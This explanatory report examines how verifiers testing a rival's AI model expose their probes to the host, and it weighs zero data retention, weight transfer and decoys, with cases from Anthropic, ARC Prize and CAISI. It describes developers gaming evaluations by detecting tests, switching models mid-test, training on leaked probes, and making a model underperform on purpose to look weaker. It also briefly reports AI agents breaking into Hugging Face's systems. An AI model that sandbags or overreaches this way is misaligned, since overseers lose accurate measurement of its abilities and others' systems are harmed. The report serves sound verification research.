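# How testing a rival's AI model reveals the test, and ways to prevent it

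## How running a test shows it to the party being tested

AI developers, independent test makers and government institutes measure what an AI model can do by running it on prepared tasks and scoring the results. Two states that agreed to limit their AI models would want to test each other's models this way, because neither would trust the other's claims. But whoever operates the computers a model runs on can read and copy every question the model receives. A state that tests a rival's model on the rival's computers therefore reveals the test questions to the rival.

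A *probe* is one test input or task, together with the rule for scoring it. The *verifier* chooses the probes and wants a result it can believe. The *tested party* is the state or developer that owns the model, and the *host* runs the computers on which the test takes place. The tested party is often also the host. In *Position*, a paper on outside testing of privately owned models, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) report that testers commonly reach such models through an owner-operated application programming interface (API), a channel that lets programs send requests to the model.

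### Weights, inference and the query log

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, until the model's outputs are good. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model, and anyone who copies these files can run it without the owner's help.

*Inference* means running the model on an input. The code cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, replaces each with a number, and combines these numbers with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The code picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Inference ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged, so the model retains nothing of a probe after the run, and the host has only the records it saves.

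A test is usually exposed through the *query log*, the host's record of the inputs a model received and the outputs it gave. Hosts use this log to bill customers, trace faults and look for abuse, but it can also serve as a copy of the test.

### The path of a probe

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a rival's model can find security flaws in the software that controls a power grid. The verifier's test consists of a written instruction, a folder of program files in which the verifier has planted one flaw, and a scoring rule that checks whether the model's answer names that flaw.

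A program on the verifier's machine assembles a request containing the instruction, the model's name, settings such as the maximum answer length, and a key that identifies the verifier's account. The scoring rule stays on the verifier's machine, but this gives limited protection because a host that has the question can often work out the answer. Here, the host's engineers could take as long as they liked to search the files for the flaw.

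The verifier's machine then encrypts the request and sends it over the internet. An eavesdropper along the way can record which two machines are in contact, when, and roughly how much they send, but cannot read the text.

The host's server decrypts the request and can then record the account, the network address, the time of arrival, the settings and the full input. A filter program may scan the input for forbidden requests before the server passes it to the machines that hold the weights and inference begins. The host can then record the output and how long it took to produce, along with data the verifier may never receive, such as intermediate reasoning withheld from users and the values computed inside the model. The host encrypts the answer and sends it to the verifier, which decrypts it and applies the scoring rule. The host does not receive the score, but it can grade the answer itself.

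Tasks with many steps expose more of the test. To find a flaw in a folder of files, for example, the model needs tools, such as a command that opens a file and another that runs a program. If the tools run on the verifier's machine, the model outputs a command, and the verifier's software carries it out and sends the result back to the host as new input. Because the model retains nothing between requests, each new request commonly includes the whole exchange so far. By the end, the host can have a description of every tool, the contents of every file the model opened, every result, and the order of the steps. If the tools run on the host's machines, the verifier has to supply the whole folder at the start.

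The account and timing of requests can reveal a test even when their text does not. Four thousand similarly structured requests from one account in one night look like a test, whatever they contain.

Stronger encryption of the connection would not hide the test from the host. Encryption keeps out third parties, but the host is one end of the connection and holds the key. It has to decrypt the input because ordinary inference computes on the actual tokens. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that cryptographers might one day find a way to guarantee to verifiers that an API's operator is not logging their requests, but in 2025 they knew of no existing work with that aim.

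Each call to a hosted model contains the complete test input, which the host could log, store or let slip into later training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, compares AI testing with the SAT, the American college admissions test. SAT candidates also see the questions, but the College Board keeps its live questions confidential and supervises the room, and candidates, whose memories are limited, carry little out of it.

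### Harm during the test and harm after it

A host that recognizes a probe can respond to it differently while the test is still running. It can route the request to a different version of the model, add hidden instructions, switch on filters that ordinary users never meet, or have a person rewrite the answer. The verifier then accurately measures something other than the system ordinary users get. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that inferred from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure whether an official emissions test was under way. Outside the test, the software let the emission controls underperform. Volkswagen needed software to detect tests because its cars were in other people's hands. An AI developer needs nothing so elaborate, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

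A host that keeps a probe can also use it on its next model. Its engineers can add the probe and a suitable answer to the training data, write variations on it, or test each new version of the model on the saved probes until one gives the desired results. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data *contamination*. It can happen by accident, and often does with public tests. Truong and colleagues recount that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none out of ten recent ones, which suggests memorization.

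Truong and colleagues also describe testing as a game in which the test maker moves first. The test is a function $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$ that assigns a score to every model $x$ the developer might build, and the developer then chooses $x$, at some cost, with the score in mind. As long as the questions are hidden and change from run to run, $f(x)$ is random from the developer's side, and tailoring a model to one set of questions may not raise its score. Once the developer has the questions, that randomness is gone, and the developer can choose $x$ to fit them. Openness can still be the better policy if developers respond to knowledge of a test by making the model better at what the test measures, but a verifier has little reason to assume that a rival will do this.

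The tested party may also cheat to get a lower score. Under an agreement that limits dangerous abilities, it would want its model to look weaker than it is. It could save the probes from one test and train its next model to fail only at those tasks or similar ones.

Preventing one of these two harms does not prevent the other. If the host deletes every input as soon as it answers, it cannot use the probes to prepare the next model, but it may already have given the test special treatment. If the verifier writes a new probe that no outsider has seen, the developer cannot have trained on it, but the host may still recognize the account that sent it. A probe that the host keeps can also do harm unrelated to scores. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may themselves contain sensitive information, as Bucknall and colleagues note, so a state that sends them to a rival also reveals some of what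 its own experts know and worry about.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues give the conflict a formal definition. Call the model's owner $M$ and the external evaluator $E$; these are the tested party and the verifier. Let $I_M$ and $I_E$ be the information each has. Within its own information each has a private set, $P_M \subset I_M$ and $P_E \subset I_E$, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also requires something of the other for the test to go ahead: $R_E \subset I_M$ is what the evaluator requires from the owner, and $R_M \subset I_E$ is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if one side requires something that the other wants to hide. The problem is *mutual* if this holds in both directions:

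$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset.$$

In words, the owner is hiding something the evaluator needs, and the evaluator is hiding something the owner needs. (The paper's one-line explanation of $P_M \cap R_E$ swaps the two parties, but its definitions allow only this reading.) "Information" here includes access to a model or a data set, as well as assurances, such as an assurance that what the other side supplied is genuine.

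The weights belong in $P_M$ and the probes in $P_E$, but it is less obvious whether they also belong in the sets of required things. A verifier that only wants to observe behavior does not strictly need to read the weights. It does need those weights to process its probes, and it needs to know that they were the right weights, since an owner could present one version for testing and deploy another. Access to the model's internals would make many tests more efficient and harder to fool, and methods that interpret those internals require it.

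The owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and handling its access securely. It has no explicit need to read the probes, but watching the requests is the easiest way to get that assurance. Its worry is reasonable, because researchers have shown that carefully chosen queries to a commercial model, combined with the probabilities it returns, can reveal details of its internal structure. An evaluator from a rival state could use a test session to do the same.

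For a test of behavior, each side needs a calculation run on the other's secret and some assurance about it, but neither strictly needs to read the secret. This makes a *double-blind evaluation* conceivable, in which the verifier does not see the weights and the tested party does not see the probes. A test on the owner's servers protects the weights but not the probes.

Some people think letting the owner watch a test can make it more effective. After an outside audit, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues, who quote this statement, accept the point but argue that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access to the model, though they would sometimes rediscover what the owner already knew. Their argument is stronger between rival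 states, because the verifier could hardly tell an offer of help from an attempt to learn the test.

### What changes between rival states

Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that external evaluations today rely almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting adversarially. They examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement, and for that case they plan instead for a well-resourced state that is trying to defeat the check.

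A company that breaks a promise not to log a customer's requests risks a lawsuit, but two rival states share no court that could order either of them to produce its server records. A state also has more reason to cheat, since it may gain a military or economic lead. The verifier cannot see the other side's logs without permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, class inspections of AI developers among the methods that need the inspected state's consent. Even with consent, an inspector who finds an empty server cannot rule out a copy of the logs elsewhere, because copying a log leaves the original unchanged. For the same reason, an honest host cannot easily prove that it kept nothing.

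Reports on US–China diplomacy up to late November 2026 describe talks about AI risk but mention no agreement for either state to test the other's models. At their Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying of American technology at the summit, "I'm not looking to open it up." Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for reporting incidents but no technological cooperation.

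The nearest thing to joint testing was a statement by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on November 10 that the US and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). States can compare methods without probing each other's models. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent described an agreement that humans must take part in major military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ noted in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that nobody had given any details. These accounts cover only one pair of rivals, and a secret arrangement would not appear in them.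 Without a public example of joint testing to study, most of the evidence on how to protect probes comes from companies, test makers and government institutes, whose hosts had far less reason to cheat.

### Four answers

The verifier can run its probes on the host's servers and rely on *zero data retention*, the host's promise to delete inputs and outputs after answering each request. The tested party can instead give the verifier a copy of the weights to run on machines the verifier controls. The two sides can also run the model and the probes together in a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's operator should be unable to read it. Or the verifier can assume that the host keeps everything and use each probe only once.

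## Testing on the host's servers under a promise not to keep logs

The simplest of the four answers is to leave everything where it is and rely on the host's promise to delete the probes. Test makers, AI companies and the European Union have all written rules based on such a promise, but for parties with far more reason than rival states to stay on good terms.

### Why testers accept the arrangement

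Verifiers test on the host's servers partly because it costs them less. The verifier needs an account, a program that sends requests and money for tokens, while the host supplies and maintains the machines. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that sets reasoning puzzles for AI models, caps spending at $10,000 per run in its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*. Some testers get their tokens free. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, accepts no fee, but its *Featured Research* page credits companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with providing access and tokens.

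The weights also stay on the host's servers. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, agree to keep a register of every device and location that stores their unreleased weights, since each copy must be guarded. A test over an API adds no entry to that register.

Testing the hosted service shows the verifier what users get, which can differ a good deal from what the weights can do. In June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 behind classifiers, programs that screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. The service refused flagged prompts or sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the tester Vals AI's results on a set of graduate-level science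 questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. A test of the weights alone would have produced neither score, because it would have bypassed the classifiers.

This advantage shrinks under an agreement to limit dangerous abilities. A state can remove its own filters at any time, so the verifier needs to know what the model can do without them and must rely on the host to provide an unfiltered version. The Fable 5 case also shows how easily a host can switch models in the middle of a test. In Anthropic's own coding tool, a separate log recorded the switch, but the answer didn't show it. Testers knew to search the logs because Anthropic had disclosed the practice, but a host that meant to deceive them would have left no record of the switch.

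A developer that watches an audit can also help with it. In a passage Bucknall and colleagues quote, Anthropic said it could have helped auditors from ARC (now METR, and a different organization from ARC Prize) because of its "deep technical knowledge of our models". This is plausible, because a developer knows which tools and settings bring out a model's best work, and an auditor who has to discover them may underestimate the model. But a developer that shapes the test also makes it less independent, even when the auditor is not a rival.

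### What zero data retention covers

Early users of ChatGPT often gave away test questions without any promise about what would happen to them. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers on work with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By their count, about 42% of the work they examined had exposed test data to the company's models, and this data included some 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

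Whether a question counted as exposed depended on how it had reached OpenAI. The company's terms let it train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but from March 2023 it promised not to train on API requests unless the customer agreed. OpenAI's servers received the full question either way. The 4.7 million samples are therefore those OpenAI was free to train on, and nobody outside the company knows how many it used.

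Zero data retention is a stronger promise than not training on the data, because a host can refrain from training on a question and still keep it. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest", meaning on disk or in other lasting storage, after returning the response. A customer has to ask Anthropic's sales team for this protection, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organization.

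Several exceptions in those terms, as they stood in late November 2026, would affect a tester. Batch processing, a natural choice for sending thousands of questions, stores data for 29 days. If the model runs programs on Anthropic's machines, Anthropic may keep data from those sessions for up to 30 days, and it keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. The API does not block these features for customers with zero data retention, so a careless tester can have data stored without noticing. Tools that run on the customer's own machine are safer, so in the power-grid test the verifier would do better to keep the folder of program files on its own machine and let the model request them one at a time.

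The most awkward exception is that Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under zero data retention, if its automated safety systems flag the session. Such systems look for questions about attacking power grids or making pathogens, so the host could, for a legitimate reason, keep the verifier's most sensitive probes the longest.

Anthropic withdrew the option for its strongest models. From June 9, 2026, it required 30 days of storage for every prompt to what it calls Covered Models, including Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and a filter that checks each prompt alone can miss the pattern. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, and a tamper-proof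 log records each time an approved reviewer opens one. Anthropic also runs that log, so it gives little assurance to a customer who distrusts the company.

Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement in September after business customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company had heard from more than 100 of them, many in regulated industries that could not use a model whose host stored their data. Eligible customers could now use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until Anthropic finished a system that would put the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control. OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring misuse without retaining prompts a month earlier. Anthropic's late November terms still list Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the more restricted Mythos models, as requiring 30 days of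 storage unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exception.

A verifier with a customer-held log would know what the log contained, but the host could still make a second copy, because the prompts would pass through its servers in readable form. The episode also shows how quickly a host can revise its promise. An agreement between states could fix the terms for years, but there would still be a legitimate reason to keep logs, and a state that wanted to keep its rival's test prompts could say, as Anthropic did, that it needed the records to catch criminals.

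### The European clause on test inputs

Signatories to the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, promise not to damage an outside evaluation by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluators' "express permission". A host that reads probes as they arrive, recognizes a test and gives it special treatment could still keep a zero-retention promise, but it would break this one. Read literally, the clause would even require a developer to get permission before its safety filters scanned a tester's prompts. The Code also puts the burden on the developer, whereas a customer has to request zero data retention.

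The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out. It also excuses developers from outside evaluation if their model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. That description need not contain the questions, but a later reader could learn a good deal from it about how the tests worked.

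The Code gives evaluators no procedure for checking that a developer has complied. The EU's AI Office can ask for documentation, but the developer writes it. A private contract has the same problem, because the injured party can sue only if it learns of the breach.

### ARC Prize's semi-private tasks

ARC Prize has organized its tests to account for the possibility that such promises fail. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two unpublished sets of 120 tasks each in its ARC-AGI-2 test. Tasks in the "semi-private" set have been sent to commercial APIs, so they carry some risk of leakage. The fully private set is used for final scoring in the organization's competition and in theory carries no such risk. Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private tasks of an earlier version of the test, because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers.

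The ARC Prize Foundation currently requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider whose hosted model it tests, and signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. It turns off web search during tests because a search query could send part of a task to the open internet. It acknowledges that tasks may still leak over time, and releases a new version of the test roughly every year to replace exposed tasks.

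The foundation also watches the gap between models' scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so if the gap narrows over the years, developers may have started to fit their models to the semi-private ones as well. But a model good enough to solve nearly everything would also close the gap without such fitting. When outsiders submit a system for verification, the foundation accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results agree within 3 percentage points for ARC-AGI-2, or within 10 or 15 for other versions. A rival host that held both sets of questions could manipulate the gap by adjusting its model until the two scores agreed.

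Commercial incentives are another safeguard. The foundation tests only commercial APIs that earn more than $10 million a month, because it expects a company with so many paying customers to need a model that works on their problems, not just ARC's. A military model has no paying customers, and a state that wanted its model to look weak would have no such incentive to make it perform well.

When Anthropic introduced 30-day storage for Fable 5, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would publish results if it could get them without handing over the questions. This protected its tasks but left it without a score. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to outside testing being voluntary, since a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the test. A treaty could require the host to take part, with consequences for refusing, but it would not make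 the host's promise any easier to check.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators to their offices and give them access like an employee's. The promises came after OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that a test of the finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's own procedures.

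Anthropic began in October by giving six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share almost anything with the researchers except customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance.

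OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. METR will examine one large training run, and Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety group, objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees.

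None of this prevents the developer from seeing a probe. The published terms govern what evaluators may see, whom they may question and what they may publish. They give the evaluator more access to the company but don't limit what the company can see of the evaluator's work. They may even expose more of the test, because an evaluator who works on a company computer could leave the company access to drafts, scoring rules and notes that an outside tester would keep private.

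Embedded evaluators could check whether the host keeps logs. METR has said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to a company's code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this standard in criticizing OpenAI's terms. Someone with that access could read the server software and see whether it saves test inputs, which would be better evidence than a promise. But OpenAI has agreed to much less. Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), if an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had kept a tester's questions, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Otherwise, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

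### Hiding part of the test

A verifier that doubts the host's promise can try to send less than the whole test, or to disguise what it sends. It might begin by keeping the answers back. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a way to publish a test on a dangerous subject without publishing its solutions. The method relies on a cryptographic hash function $H$, which turns any text into a short string that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse except by guessing. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$, the test maker can publish $q$ and

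$$h = H(q \,\Vert\, a),$$

where $\Vert$ means that one text follows the other. Anyone can then put the question to a model, take its answer $\hat{a}$, and check whether $H(q \,\Vert\, \hat{a}) = h$. A match shows that the model was right, and a failed attempt reveals nothing except that this answer was wrong.

This method hides the answer only if the answer is hard to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four attempts. Even if a question has a million plausible answers and each attempt takes a second, a thousand processors can try them all in about 17 minutes. The method also needs answers with one exact form, which rules out tasks such as writing a working program. The larger drawback for a verifier is that the host still receives the question. The method protects only the scoring rule, which never had to leave the verifier's machine.

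Decoys give a verifier's test questions a little protection. Suppose a verifier mixes 100 real questions with 900 decoys and sends all 1,000 in random order. If the host cannot tell them apart, any question it picks from the log has only a 10% chance of being real. The host may not learn which subjects worry the verifier most, and an engineer with time to study 50 questions would see only about five real ones. But the log still contains all 100 real questions, so a host that trains its next model on the entire log prepares it for every one of them and needs only some extra computing to process the decoys.

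The verifier has to pay for ten times as many answers and write 900 convincing decoys. If the decoys are shorter, easier or on milder subjects than the real probes, the host can pick them out, perhaps with the help of its own model. If they are as good as real probes, the verifier might prefer to use them as probes. Decoys also don't hide that a test is under way if they all come from the verifier's account, so the host can treat the whole session differently without knowing which questions count.

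An account with no visible link to the verifier deals with that problem better. The probes arrive among millions of requests from ordinary users, which serve as decoys, and a host that does not recognize a test cannot easily treat it differently. But the host still records the text of each probe, and if it later learns what one looked like, it can search all its accounts for similar questions. The verifier therefore has to spread its questions out and vary their form. Hundreds of near-identical prompts would also resemble the attacks that Anthropic's monitoring looks for.

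A verifier who uses an anonymous account also loses other protections. Anthropic offers zero data retention only at the request of a known organization, so an anonymous user cannot get it. Outside testers who probe for dangerous behavior usually work under a legal safe harbor, an agreement that protects them from penalties for breaking the terms of use, and an anonymous user has none. Between rival states, the host could mistake the test for espionage or an attack. The verifier would also face the same filters as the public, and those on Fable 5 blocked nearly all of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity. The method also works only on models that outsiders can use, and a state that breaks an agreement to limit dangerous abilities has little reason to sell access to the offending model.

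### Why the promise cannot be checked

Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider can confirm that a host has followed a zero-retention policy, and add that it is unclear whether outside evaluators currently get such terms. Compliance is hard to verify because the host can save the questions at any point where its machines handle the readable text, and the copy would be small. Four thousand questions of 2,000 words each come to roughly 50 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick. An inspector who finds no logging code in the approved software would still have to show that no other program had access to the same memory.

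Later tests, too, can suggest that the host broke its promise but can't confirm that the host kept it. If a new model solves the verifier's old probes but fails at fresh ones of equal difficulty, the verifier has grounds for suspicion. If there is no such gap, the host may have deleted the probes, or it may have kept them out of the training data and used them only to choose among versions of its next model. No test result distinguishes a host that did this from an honest one.

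What remains is deterrence. Let $G$ be what the host gains from secretly keeping the probes, $p$ the chance that the verifier finds out, and $L$ what the host would lose if that happened. A host that cares only about its own advantage keeps its promise if

$$pL > G.$$

For a company, $L$ can be large. Its business customers care about retention, as Anthropic discovered, and the ARC Prize Foundation threatens to void the results of anyone who manipulates its tests and ban them permanently. Such losses may keep a company honest even when $p$ is small. But a state can bring $p$ close to zero by storing the log on a machine no inspector will ever see, and then even a severe penalty deters little. The state will keep its promise only if the probes are worth almost nothing to it.

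## Giving the verifier its own copy of the weights

If the tested party gives the verifier a copy of its model's weights, the verifier can run the model on machines it controls and keep the probes, tools and scoring rule there. The tested party never receives the test questions, so it cannot log them. However, it has to rely on the verifier's promise not to misuse the weights.

### From transfer to deletion

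The owner can send the weights over the internet or carry them on a disk. In May 2025, OpenAI hand-delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes a company representative arriving with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. Van der Weij quotes the passage on the forum LessWrong.

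The verifier also needs code that can run the weights, and if that code comes from the owner, it could leak the probes. AMD's *DeepSeek V4 Pro NVFP4* and FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* both give commands for launching DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with an option that lets the launching program execute code supplied with the model. A hostile owner could hide a routine in that code that copies each input and sends it to the owner. The verifier can read the code first, but it is safer to disconnect the machine from every outside network before running the first probe, and to reconnect it only after erasing the disks. This also stops a model with tools from sending anything out.

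Next, a program loads the weights into the memory of GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The verifier chooses the maximum length of inputs and answers, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request) and the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. Bad choices can make a good model look weak. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing office, had this problem in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written for such questions. The prompt only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence.

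To find such errors without using up a secret question, the verifier can run a public test for which the owner has reported a score. If the verifier gets the same score, the set-up probably works. This check is weaker between rivals, because an owner that wants its model to look weak could report a low score and recommend settings that reproduce it. The verifier should therefore also try its own settings. It can try as many as it likes, because the owner can't see the runs or charge for them by the token.

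A copy also lets the verifier look inside the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation methods that require the weights, including reading the values computed inside the model and altering them to change its behavior. The verifier can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which matters if the owner could do the same in a war.

If the agreement requires it, the verifier deletes its copy of the weights when testing ends. The owner cannot confirm the deletion, for the same reason that a verifier cannot confirm that its probes have been deleted from someone else's server. The copy could also be stolen for as long as it exists.

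### The hardware for one copy

DeepSeek says V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Most of them belong to "experts", blocks of the network of which only some are used for each token, so producing a token uses only 49 billion parameters, about 3%. But the next token may need different experts, so the host normally keeps all of them in memory.

DeepSeek stores the experts' parameters in 4 bits each, or half a byte, and most of the others in 8 bits. If every parameter took only 4 bits, the weights would occupy

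$$1.6 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 800 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

The real files must be somewhat larger. An H200, one of the NVIDIA GPUs that CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least six H200s. Each exchange in progress takes up more memory. A common server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes. AMD's command splits its compressed version of the model across eight GPUs, while FriendliAI's command runs a later version on one machine with four of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips.

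If a GPU rents for $4 an hour, a server with eight of them costs about $23,000 for a month of continuous use. Testing thousands of long tasks quickly would take several such servers, but a state can easily afford them. Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos that received o3, has 2,560 chips that each include a GPU, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Moving the files is also quick, since 800 gigabytes take about 11 minutes over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second.

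Developers often keep the size of closed models secret, so a closed model may need more hardware than this. A rival state may also have built its model to run on chips the verifier does not own. The verifier would then have to convert the model and show that the conversion had not weakened it.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The clearest cross-border example of this method is American testing of Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first round, in September 2025, which included private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

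In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Instead of querying DeepSeek's API, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on H200 and B200 GPUs in the cloud, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To rule out set-up errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI (2026) then compared V4 with American models on nine tests. Two of these used non-public questions: PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating command-line programs between programming languages, and ARC Prize's semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The table gives CAISI's results on five of the nine.

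| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | public | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

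DeepSeek received no PortBench tasks when CAISI tested V4, so CAISI can use the same tasks on DeepSeek's next model. But CAISI tested the American models through cloud-based APIs, which meant sending the tasks to other organizations' computers and trusting those organizations with them. It also ran V4 on cloud machines. A verifier with more sensitive probes would want to own the machines and the building that houses them.

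The results do not show whether DeepSeek cheated. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. One explanation for the gap is that DeepSeek had trained on the public questions. But V4 also trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose questions are public. Opus 4.6, an American model, was 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 18 points behind on PortBench, so PortBench may produce larger gaps between strong models. Developers also tend to report the tests their models do well on.

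The 34-point gap on PortBench is unlikely to be due to chance, since CAISI later reported standard errors of 5.4 points for V4 and 2.6 for GPT-5.5. V4 was worse at this task, but the gap is little evidence of how DeepSeek had trained it. To detect contamination, CAISI would have needed public and secret questions of the same kind and difficulty.

CAISI could do all this because DeepSeek had already published the weights. It needed no permission or treaty, and the test revealed none of DeepSeek's secrets. CAISI had tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, after its developer released the weights in November 2025. A state is unlikely to publish the weights of a forbidden model, so to test one the verifier would need weights that the owner wants to keep secret.

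### Closed models on government machines

American companies have placed closed models on secure government systems, partly so that classified questions stay there. The case closest to a test began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, started checking whether Claude could help someone build one. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a top-secret environment. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, helped Anthropic prepare the model for government use.

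Anthropic provided the model, and NNSA's experts supplied the questions and decided what the company could learn from them. By Anthropic's account, after a year of testing NNSA gave it a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, worded to avoid exposing classified details to the company's staff. Anthropic also received some example prompts, which it used to generate hundreds of artificial ones and build a classifier. In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts with no false alarms, and NNSA checked the results. A verifier can therefore help a developer fix a problem without handing over the probes that revealed it, although Anthropic did receive some hints about what its testers feared.

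Neither Axios nor Anthropic says who operated the machines or whether NNSA's staff could copy the weights. A model can run on a government's secure network while a contractor controls access to the weights. If that happened here, NNSA had private use of the model without its own copy.

A legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed more about who controls such a system. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after a disagreement over military uses of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said in a court filing that it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. According to a sworn declaration summarized in AIChief's *Pentagon & Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals*, a contractor runs the system, which has no connection to outside networks, and Anthropic cannot read what users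 type or install an update without the Pentagon's approval and help.

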